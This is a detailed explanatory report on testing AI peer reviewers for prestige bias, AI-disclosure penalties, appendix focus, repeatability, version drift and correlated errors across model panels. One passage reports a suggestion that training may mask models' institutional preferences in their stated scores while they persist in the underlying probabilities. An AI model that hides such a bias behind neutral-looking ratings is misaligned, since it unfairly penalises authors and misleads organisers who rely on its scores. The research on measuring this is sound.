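A reviewer also has to judge whether a paper is new and whether it matters, which are the hardest judgments to check. Zubeldia and colleagues left both out of their benchmark because they are difficult to quantify. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues rated the significance of each criticism, but not of the paper itself.

Later publication offers a partial check on an AI evaluator's ratings. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate papers presented at two finance meetings in 2024, then checked which ones the three leading finance journals published within two years. After accounting for the authors' reputation, papers that scored one standard deviation higher had a 44% higher chance of publication in those journals. All of this predictive value came from the model's ratings of correctness and exposition,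 and none from its ratings of originality and significance. Instructing the model to give weight to importance did not help.

This could mean that GPT-4o was poor at recognising original work, or that the journals did not reliably reward it. Publication decisions are noisy human judgments too, so they cannot show which explanation is right. A newer model might also do better. But the result is a reason not to assume that an AI reviewer that is good at finding errors is also good at judging importance. Turner similarly argues that an accountable person should still decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal.

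Novelty can be partly checked by looking for an earlier paper that already contains the result. An organiser could give an AI papers whose main finding is known to have appeared before and see whether it finds the earlier work. Access to the literature would probably matter a great deal. When Zubeldia and colleagues planted false statements about cited papers in astrophysics, Skepthical, which always retrieves the papers it checks, caught 46.7% of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already, several systems that weren't required to retrieve papers did as well as Skepthical, catching close to 60%.

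## Testing for prestige bias and other irrelevant influences

An AI reviewer could catch every planted error in a paper and still score the paper higher because its author works at Harvard. Planted-error tests don't reveal this bias, because every copy of the paper has the same author. The bias can even raise the AI reviewer's score on agreement tests if the human reviewers share it. To detect it, a tester has to change the author and keep the rest of the paper the same.

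### How to run a swap test

A swap test gives the evaluator the same text twice, with one irrelevant detail changed. The work is equally good both times, so a consistent difference in score must come from that detail.

It is hard to test human reviewers by showing them the same paper under different author names, because a reviewer who has already read the paper will recognise it. Experiments on people therefore give each version to a different, randomly chosen group of reviewers, and differences between the groups add to the margin of error. A model can start each session with no memory of the last one, so it can judge the same paper under every name.

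Suppose an AI scores 100 papers twice, once with a famous institution listed and once with a lesser-known one, and gives an average of 0.2 points more under the famous one. If the differences for individual papers have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.8 / √100 = 0.16, so the bias is probably between 0.04 and 0.36 points. Repeating each review many times would measure the bias on these papers more precisely, but only testing more papers would show whether it holds for others.

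An evaluator that gives every paper a 5 would show no bias. The tester therefore also needs to make a change that should affect the score, such as planting a serious error, to confirm that the evaluator responds to anything.

Testers often swap several details, such as gender, ethnicity and seniority, and compare many subgroups. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Holm's correction, a standard remedy, requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

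### Prestige bias in human reviewers

In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments and replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones. They then resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws.

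Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so we don't know how many the journals would have rejected with those names. The journals turned down about 80% of all submissions. If the resubmitted articles faced the same odds, there would be a 44% chance that the journals rejected at least eight of nine. If the rejection rate was 50%, roughly the rate for accepted papers in the NeurIPS rerun experiments, the chance would be only 2%. The true rejection rate for published articles is probably between 50% and 80%, so the result could reflect prestige bias, ordinary noise or both.

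Okike and colleagues (2016) added the missing comparison group. They wrote a fake manuscript with five subtle errors for an orthopaedics journal and named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), 87% of the 62 reviewers who saw the authors' names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the 57 who did not. The 19-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) explains that the reviewers knew a study would take place sometime in the coming year and could opt out. The sample may therefore exclude some of the journal's usual reviewers.

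Both of these experiments used few manuscripts, but Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested a whole conference on web search and data mining. Each paper had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. In the journal version, they estimated that visible names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. For a paper with a famous author, this would raise a 50% chance of a positive recommendation to 62%.

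The two groups of reviewers at the conference differed in how they bid for papers as well as in what they knew about the authors. Those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and preferred papers from top institutions. A reviewer who chose a paper partly for its authors may judge it differently from one who chose it for its topic. *The role of author identities in peer review* also cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

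In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) found the largest effect. They invited some 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper for a journal. Two members of their team had written it: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher with 42. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% of those who saw only Smith's name agreed to review it, compared with 30.7% who saw no name and 28.5% who saw only Inoua's.

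People who agree to review a paper because they admire its author may also judge it more kindly. To avoid this problem, Huber and colleagues took reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author and randomly gave them a version of the paper that named Smith, Inoua, or no one. Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. Few authors differ in status as much as these two, so the bias in an ordinary comparison is probably smaller.

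Experiments like these are rare. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that authors usually can't submit a paper to two places at once, and that conferences are reluctant to experiment with decisions that affect people's careers. The results also don't all agree. A recent field study of conference submissions compared anonymous with named review, and UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes the study's answer on fairness as more complicated than many people expect. There is good evidence that names can influence reviewers, but no single figure for how much.

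### Swapping institutions in AI reviews

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on ten research articles from *PNAS*. Each article was given one of 40 invented authors, whose names suggested a gender and an ethnicity, and one of four real universities. Harvard was paired with Bridgewater State University, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. The second university in each pair is in the same state as the first but has much less research prestige, which keeps the effect of prestige mostly separate from that of location.

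The model judged every combination of article, author and university 50 times, which produced 80,000 answers to each of five prompts. It acted as an editor in two prompts and as a reviewer in three. The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1.0% lower, and the reviewer scored them 0.6% lower. On the 100-point scale that Howell and colleagues used, neither gap exceeds one point. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but the margin of error was about as large as the rise.

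Gender and ethnicity changed the quality scores by 0.3% or less on average. Howell and colleagues also compared subgroups, and the clearest result that remained significant after Holm's correction involved recommendations to reject, where the disadvantage of being a woman was 1.6 percentage points larger at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. The other gender and ethnicity effects that remained significant were differences of 0.5% or less in quality scores.

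These results are less general than the large number of responses suggests. *PNAS* had already accepted all ten articles, and the model seldom recommended rejecting any of them. A one-point change in score rarely alters the verdict on such a paper, but it could for one near the cutoff, so Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to persist and perhaps grow on weaker submissions.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) had nine models review 252 ICLR 2025 submissions, half of them accepted. Each model reviewed every submission with the author affiliation set to each of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. The study compared the ratings for every pairing of a higher-ranked with a lower-ranked university. On accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini favoured the higher-ranked university in 15.3% of comparisons, favoured the lower-ranked one in 6.2%, and gave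 equal ratings in the rest. All nine models leaned towards the higher-ranked universities.

This test isolates prestige less well than the one by Howell and colleagues. The lower-ranked universities included Gondar in Ethiopia, the higher-ranked ones included MIT, and the authors' names matched the university's country, so some of the difference may be a response to nationality. Gender effects were smaller and varied in direction between models. Most models gave higher ratings to a senior researcher than to an undergraduate, and all favoured an author with 100 publications at top venues over one with none.

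#### Preferences that the stated score hides

Most of these comparisons ended in a tie because the models gave whole-number ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues looked for smaller differences in seven of the models by using the probabilities behind each rating. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every number it could write. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding up the results gives an expected rating:

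expected rating = Σ (rating × probability of that rating)

Suppose that when the listed affiliation is a famous university, a model assigns a probability of 15% to a 5, 55% to a 6 and 30% to a 7. The expected rating is 0.15 × 5 + 0.55 × 6 + 0.30 × 7 = 6.15. With a lesser-known university, the probabilities are 25%, 55% and 20%, and the expected rating is 5.95. The model's most likely rating is 6 in both cases, so the stated ratings would show no bias.

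For Llama 3.1 70B, 97.2% of comparisons on accepted papers were ties when based on stated ratings, but only 15.5% were ties when based on expected ratings. The expected rating was higher for the higher-ranked university in 56.8% of comparisons and for the lower-ranked one in 27.7%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make models behave well may be masking their preferences without removing them.

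Rounding could produce the same pattern without any masking. These percentages also measure only how often one university wins, so even a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. Among the untied comparisons for Ministral 8B, the higher-ranked university won 74% of the time on stated ratings and 72% on expected ratings. The expected ratings revealed the preference in many more comparisons, but the preference was no more one-sided. That preference would start to affect decisions if a conference used expected ratings to break ties.

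#### Whether the preferences change decisions

In the 2025 preprint of the study, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also simulated acceptance decisions for four models. They set each model's acceptance cutoff using reviews with no author information, then added a university and counted how many decisions changed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding a lower-ranked university turned 17.5% of accepted papers into rejections, compared with 10.3% for a higher-ranked one, so about 7 points of the change were due to the university's rank. Across the four models, this difference ranges from 2 to 7 points, counting both accepted and rejected papers.

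A test for prestige bias needs to compare two universities, rather than a famous university with none. One of the models, QwQ 32B, changed 21.4% of rejections to acceptances when the author was from a higher-ranked university, but also 17.5% when the author was from a lower-ranked one. Howell and colleagues similarly found that giving the author any name and university lowered recommendations to reject by 1.7 points. Comparing only a Harvard paper with an anonymous one would confuse this general effect with prestige bias.

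The written reviews sometimes mention the university directly, as in "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Human reviewers might defend the same reasoning, since nobody can check everything in a paper and an institution's record may be some evidence about the rest. Howell and colleagues accept that an affiliation can be informative in real life, but argue that it adds nothing when the text is identical. That is true of the experiment, although the reviewer doesn't know the text is identical. Fairness is a better reason to ignore affiliations, because using them penalises people who do good work at lesser-known places, even if affiliations are informative on average.

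### Studies that found little or no bias

Shen, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, concluded that none of the five models they tested had an affiliation bias. Each model read 200 papers on organ transplantation and guessed which quarter of the field's journal rankings each paper came from. It did this with no affiliation shown, with a prestigious one and with a less prestigious one. The association between affiliation and guess was not statistically significant for any model, although two came close.

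The models were poor at the task. They chose the correct quarter about 25% to 35% of the time, when chance would give 25%, and they put most papers in the middle two quarters. A model that responds so little to a paper's content may respond little to its author too. The contrast in prestige was also weak. Shen and colleagues chose the institutions from a citation ranking with the US National Institutes of Health at the top, but the one at the bottom, the Walter Reed Army Institute, is itself a well-known research centre.

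The published counts are weak evidence of a small bias. All five models placed more papers in the top half of the rankings when the affiliation was prestigious. Together they placed papers in the top half in 536 of 1,000 judgments with the prestigious affiliation, compared with 515 with the less prestigious one. This gap of 2.1 percentage points could be due to chance, but it's similar to the effects in some studies that did report a bias. Shen and colleagues also used a test that ignores that the same papers appeared under each affiliation. Comparing each paper's placements across affiliations would have given them a better chance of detecting a small effect.

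*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* also found no effect of identity, using two models and 165 ICLR 2026 papers. Qwen2.5-VL's scores averaged 7.44 for papers with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 for those with less prestigious ones, while Pixtral-Large's averaged 7.13 and 7.08. However, when the models read anonymous papers without figures, their scores averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 whether the papers were clear rejections, borderline or clear acceptances. The less prestigious institutions were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned anything about their reputations.

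### Whether AI amplifies the bias

We can compare the human and AI results by converting both to the odds of a favourable verdict. Differences in percentage points would be misleading because some papers were almost certain to get a favourable verdict under any name.

| Study | Comparison | Favourable verdicts | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, people | Nobel laureate and unknown author | 77% and 35% | 6.2 |
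| Okike and colleagues, people | Famous authors and no names | 87% and 68% | 3.1 |
| Tomkins and colleagues, people | Top university, affiliation visible and hidden | – | 1.6 |
| Howell and colleagues, AI | Prestigious and less prestigious university | 93.3% and 92.8% | 1.08 |
| Shen and colleagues, AI | Prestigious and less prestigious affiliation | 53.6% and 51.5% | 1.09 |

For Huber and for Howell, a favourable verdict is any recommendation other than rejection. For Shen, it is a guess that the paper belongs in the top half of the journal rankings. The table omits the decision changes that Macharla Vasu and colleagues simulated, because converting them to odds would require each model's original acceptance rate on the same papers.

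The human effects in the table are larger, but the comparison is not fair. Two of the human experiments used very famous people, while the AI studies used ordinary affiliations. The study by Tomkins and colleagues is the closest match to the one by Howell and colleagues, since both concern universities, but Tomkins's papers ranged from weak to strong, while Howell's had all been published. None of the experiments gave the same papers and names to both people and AI. Howell and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study and say that it can't show whether AI amplifies human bias.

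A widely cited comparison between GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and human reviewers has a similar problem. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts under 30 affiliations. Its acceptance rates differed by 1.7 points between higher- and lower-ranked affiliations, compared with 12.5 points for human reviewers. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006), the source of the human figure, studied real submissions to heart-research meetings in years when reviewers could see who the authors were and years when they could not. The two studies used different abstracts, institutions and methods, all of which could have contributed to the difference between their results.

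The models in these AI studies are also old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might have a stronger preference. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) compared four models' scores for abstracts with and without an invented CV or the name of a famous researcher. These additions influenced the smaller models less than the larger ones. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that more world knowledge may make a model more vulnerable, because that knowledge includes who is famous. The study covered only four models, all from 2024 or earlier, so its results are a reason to test newer models but can't predict how they will behave.

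The evidence so far weakly suggests that AI reviewers are less biased than people. But even an AI with a smaller bias could give prestige more influence over some decisions, because its scores may also be less noisy.

### Why bias matters more when noise is low

Suppose a conference accepts papers that score above a cutoff, and a paper's quality puts it exactly at the cutoff. Random error is as likely to push its score up as down, so the paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. Now suppose having a famous author adds 0.3 points to the score. If the random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the advantage is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations, and the chance of acceptance rises to about 65%. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the advantage is 1.5 standard deviations and the chance rises to about 93%.

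A small bias has limited influence when scores are noisy, because chance determines most outcomes near the cutoff. As scores become more consistent, the bias comes to determine nearly all of those outcomes. Averaging several reviews also increases the bias's influence, because it reduces only the noise.

The effect is much smaller over a whole conference. A paper one point below the cutoff has an 11% chance of acceptance when the noise is 0.8, and a 0.3-point advantage raises this to 19%. When the noise is 0.2, the paper has almost no chance with or without the advantage. Suppose papers' quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the conference accepts the top 30%, and a few authors have the 0.3-point advantage. About 39% of their papers are then accepted when the noise is 0.8, and 41% when it is 0.2. Reducing noise therefore concentrates the unfairness on papers near the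 cutoff more than it increases the total.

The kind of error also matters to the people who wrote those papers. An author rejected because of noise has a fresh chance at the next conference, but one rejected because of bias will probably lose points again if that conference uses the same evaluator.

### Statements about AI use

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) shows how much the effect of a bias depends on the scores. Starting with its 2027 edition, ICLR requires every submission to include a section on how the authors used AI. Leysen and colleagues replaced only the text of that section in 150 of these submissions. Each new statement described one of six cases: no AI use, help with writing, help with code, help with research, an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, or an AI that did everything. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini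 4 Argon, rated the papers on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10.

Statements disclosing ordinary AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference, changing average ratings by between −0.07 and +0.13 points compared with a statement of no AI use. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement described the use of an agent. Argon's ratings fell by 0.48 points when it gave only a rating and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, which confirmed that they were reading the section.

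Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepted the top 27.4% of papers. They changed the statement in one accepted paper at a time from no AI use to agent use, and checked whether the reviewer would reject it in a new review. Because a reviewer can also reject an unchanged paper the second time, they subtracted the rejections that came from re-reviewing alone. After this correction, the agent statement led to the rejection of 8 to 18% of accepted papers for the reviewers with a significant penalty.

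One of the reviewers, Jev, produces a probability for each rating instead of writing text, so Leysen and colleagues could use either its most likely rating or its expected rating. Under the agent statement, the most likely rating fell by an average of 0.11 points, and another 13% of accepted papers were rejected. For the expected rating, the figures were 0.44 points and 77%. The reviews were the same in both cases, but the expected rating took 111 different values, compared with at most six for the most likely rating. Many papers' expected ratings were just above the cutoff, so a small penalty pushed most of them below it. Review forms don't currently accept expected ratings, so the 77% shows a risk of a possible design and doesn't estimate the effect at any real conference.

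The simulation also assumes that only one paper mentions an agent. If every paper mentioned one and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change. In the sample, 24 of 160 real statements described AI doing research work largely on its own, so the assumption is reasonable for now.

It's less clear that AI use is irrelevant to a paper's quality. A reviewer might reasonably worry about experiments that an AI ran, just as one might trust an experienced author. Leysen and colleagues reply that such doubts should lead the reviewer to check the evidence, not to lower the rating just because the paper discloses AI use. A practical reason to agree is that if honest authors lose points, others will understate what the AI did. A swap test can show that a detail affects the score, but the organiser has to decide whether it should.

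The study's agent statement was plainer than most real ones, and each level of AI use had only one wording, so it's hard to tell which part of a statement caused a penalty. For example, when the statement named the AI, Jev's expected rating fell by 0.73 points for ChatGPT but only 0.32 for Claude. The study did not include human reviewers, who might penalise the same statements.

### The limits of hiding names

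If a detail should not affect the review, the simplest remedy is to hide it from the reviewer. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could still require the AI-use statement but remove it before an AI reads the paper. Howell and colleagues recommend the same for names and affiliations. A model can't use information it doesn't have, whereas they cite evidence that telling a model to be fair often reduces its bias only superficially or unreliably.

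Prestige bias is difficult to test because a model may recognise the paper. Before Howell and colleagues ran their test, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles, even though it had no internet access and the journal had published the articles after the model's training data ended. Earlier drafts and news coverage had made the work recognisable. Howell and colleagues had to change the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors.

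Human reviewers often recognise well-known authors too, but anonymity can still reduce bias. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, which Howell and colleagues also cite, hiding authors' names lowered acceptance rates for those from top-ranked institutions.

A paper's acknowledgements, code links and self-citations can also identify its authors. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the researcher removed the acknowledgements and the whole reference list. That is useful in an experiment on bias, but in practice a reviewer needs the references to check whether the paper cites earlier work accurately. An AI with web access could also find a public draft, so an anonymous review needs to limit what the AI can search for.

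An organiser can test whether the model recognises anonymous papers by asking it, in a separate session, who wrote each one. If it answers correctly, hiding the names failed for that paper. A wrong answer is only partly reassuring, because the model may still have guessed that the work came from a large company or a famous laboratory. Running the test on papers that have never appeared in public also helps.

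### Weight given to the appendix

Changes to a paper's wording and presentation can raise an AI reviewer's score even when the science stays the same. AI reviewers also pay much more attention than people do to appendices, where authors usually put extra experiments and technical details. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) identified which sections of a paper each weakness listed in its reviews concerned. In AI reviews of ICLR 2027 submissions, 62.0% of the weaknesses at least partly involved the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024.

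Part of this gap may come from the choice of papers. Ghosh and colleagues required appendices of at least 15 pages for the papers that AI reviewed, but only 10 pages for those that people reviewed. A longer appendix gives reviewers more to criticise. The figures also count weaknesses that involve both the main text and the appendix. Weaknesses about the appendix alone made up 14.2% of the AI total and 4.4% of the human total, which is a smaller gap but still a threefold difference.

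Recent models seem to focus more on the appendix. GPT-5 drew less than 30% of the weaknesses it listed from appendix-related material, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol drew around 60 to 70%. Astra's figure stayed above 50% whether it received the paper through a chat window, a coding agent or direct access. When people criticised the appendix, about a third of their points concerned presentation, such as important explanations that belonged in the main text. The AI reviewers rarely raised such points, and instead asked for further experiments or statistical checks and looked for small mismatches between the appendix and the main text.

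Unlike an author's name, the appendix is a legitimate subject for a review. An AI that finds an error there has done something useful that most people don't have time for. But it would be a problem if the AI treated a missing detail on page 25 as seriously as a flaw in the main argument. Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct or whether they lowered the papers' scores, so their study shows where AI reviewers look but not whether they judge papers badly as a result.

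A swap test could show whether an evaluator's score depends on where a flaw occurs. The tester would plant the same minor flaw in an optional experiment in one copy of a paper and in the main experiment in another, then compare the drop in score. An evaluator with good judgment should lower the score much less when the flaw is in the optional experiment.

Human reviews have also shifted towards the appendix, which accounted for 6.1% of the weaknesses in ICLR reviews written in 2024, 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are copying points from AI reviews, though they can't prove it from the timing alone. If they are right, an organiser who compares an AI with human reviews from 2026 is partly comparing it with other AI, and reviews from before 2023 would make a safer human baseline.

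## Repeating the AI's review and combining several AI evaluators

A language model's output is partly random, so the same AI reviewer can give a paper a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next. An organiser can average the scores from several runs or several models. Averaging reduces noise, as it does with human reviewers, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all the runs or models share. The value of a second AI review therefore depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

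### One model, many runs

Repeatability is how often an evaluator gives the same result when it judges the same item again. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a test in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score on all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%. But all ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

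Voss considers even a one-point change between two reviews of the same paper a basic failure. That seems too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a strict requirement. A model with a 94% chance of giving its usual score on any one run would give that score ten times in a row for only 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54% of papers.

Human reviewers differ from each other more than an AI model's repeated reviews of the same paper do. The first-round ratings of a single ICLR 2025 paper had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. When *Style over Substance?* had each of its models review ten papers ten times, the standard deviation ranged from about 0.5 to 1.24 points, depending on the model. But this compares different people with repeated runs of one model, and one person reviewing a paper twice would probably vary less than two people would.

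Repeatability can be lower when a verdict combines many smaller judgments. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on open research problems, an AI judge rates each submission on a list of criteria, and a submission passes only if it meets every relevant one. If a judge repeats its rating 99% of the time on each of 20 criteria, and the changes are independent, it repeats the whole set only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Two judges graded 52 submissions four times each, and the paper compares the runs on the overall grade, the pass decisions and the individual ratings. An organiser should check the repeatability of whichever result the process will use.

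A model can also give almost the same scores every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open-weight models score 300 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave three identical scores for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen 2.5 7B for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. Noise in the human scores can't explain these low correlations, because the scores from pairs of people correlated at 0.967 on average, which puts the agreement ceiling close to 1. Llama also scored the answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen almost 10 points too high. Both models are old, so current ones would probably come closer to the human scores.

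Developers can make most models more repeatable by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. This makes the scores more consistent but no more accurate. Averaging repeated runs has the same limit. When Huang and Zhou tried it, the noise fell, but kappa at a fixed cutoff stayed between 0.046 and 0.052, because averaging inflated scores doesn't remove the inflation.

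### New versions and fixed cutoffs

Running one model repeatedly can't show how ratings will change when its developer replaces it. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared model versions on ICLR 2027 submissions, using the conference's scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Opus 4.6 gave 62% a favourable rating (3 or 4), while Opus 5.5 gave only 10% a favourable rating. Ratings changed from favourable to unfavourable for 95 papers and from unfavourable to favourable for none. On 60 of the submissions, the favourable share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

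Run-to-run noise was much smaller. When Guo re-ran these four models on a separate sample of up to 24 papers, between one and five verdicts changed.

Suppose a conference sends every paper that the AI rates below 3 to a senior reviewer. On the separate sample, this rule would select 4 of 22 papers with Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5. Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in 31% of their reviews of these papers, so by their standard Opus 4.6 was much too lenient and Opus 5.5 too strict. When Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 gave favourable ratings to 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%.

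Part of the change came from the criticisms. Guo removed the scores from the Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 reviews and had both models rate what was left. The favourable share was 35 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5's criticisms than with Opus 4.6's, and still 24 points lower after the reviews were rewritten to remove evaluative language. The rewritten Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If that check is right, Opus 5.5 found many more real problems, and a cutoff tuned to Opus 4.6 would reject papers because Opus 5.5 reviewed them more thoroughly.

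Rankings changed less between versions than verdicts did. Guo also asked each version to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' percentiles correlated at 0.73, although the shares of papers they rated favourably differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, so the new version reordered the papers somewhat. If an organiser accepted the top 30% of each version's ranking, the two versions would agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when using their ratings. However, Guo found no clear change in how well their verdicts matched the human reviewers' initial scores.

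The rankings also compare well with those of people. On 99 submissions, Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers' first-round ratings, while a third reviewer's rating correlated with that average at 0.23. The difference is 0.21, with a 95% range from −0.01 to 0.42. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had similar leads over the third reviewer. This comparison is better than the one by Huang and Zhou because it tests current models against held-out reviewers and uses scores from before most of the discussion, though it can't quite rule out a tie.

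A cutoff taken from last year's papers may not suit this year's. In Guo's study, five models reviewed samples from both years, and all five placed the ICLR 2027 papers 9 to 20 percentile points higher than the ICLR 2026 papers, even though 16 of the 40 papers in the 2026 sample had been accepted, a higher rate than is usual for the conference. Some models have also memorized details of last year's papers. Given only the titles of 60 of them, Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 and was right every time. Setting the cutoff on a random sample of this year's papers, with human reviews, avoids both problems.

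Models also vary in strictness. In Leysen and colleagues' study of AI-use statements, four of the six AI reviewers each rated between 80% and 99% of the papers weak accept or higher, while the other two gave such ratings to 7% and 17%. An average of their raw scores would depend heavily on which models were on the panel. Converting each model's scores to ranks before averaging removes the differences in strictness.

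### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Once the scores are on the same scale, the value of a panel depends on how far its members' errors overlap. Suppose *k* reviewers each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have an average correlation of *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With *n* independent reviewers, it would be σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

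*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine reviewers are equivalent to nine independent reviewers if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but to only one if they always make the same errors (*r* = 1).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Across 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

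9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Five such judges would be worth 1.95 independent ones, so the last four add an average of less than a quarter of a judge each. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1 / *r*, or 2.56.

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items.

| Task | *r* | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
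| Relation between two sentences | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, other sentences | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. It did beat its members' average accuracy, which was 67.5% in the first test, so a panel offers some protection to an organiser who can't tell which model is best. An organiser with a good set of known answers can find the best model and may not need the others.

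Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors independent. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. More complex ways of combining votes barely helped. Judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94% in the first test. Across the four sets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

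Shared errors also weaken the evidence from a unanimous vote. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items in the first test and were wrong on about 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculates that if their errors were independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would be wrong.

Human annotators did better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 for ten people. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most people chose, so a mistake most of them shared would count as correct. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks was peer review.

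### Eight AI reviewers compared with human committees

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), Mueller and co-authors ran a similar test on peer review. They had up to eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, and compared the results with the human record at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' replies, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

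Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' scores did, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 agreeing most closely. But the eight models together predicted human scores only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

If each model is as noisy as one person and human errors are independent, the formula implies that eight models are worth roughly 2.4 people when *r* is 0.33 and 3.0 when *r* is 0.24. This estimate is close to what Kohli found on very different tasks. If human errors are also correlated, the models' correlation must be higher.

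ICLR 2027 papers received about three human reviews each, so a panel of eight models may predict another reviewer's score nearly as well as the existing human panel does. But the first model is equivalent to about one human reviewer, and the other seven together add the equivalent of only 1.4 to 2.0 more.

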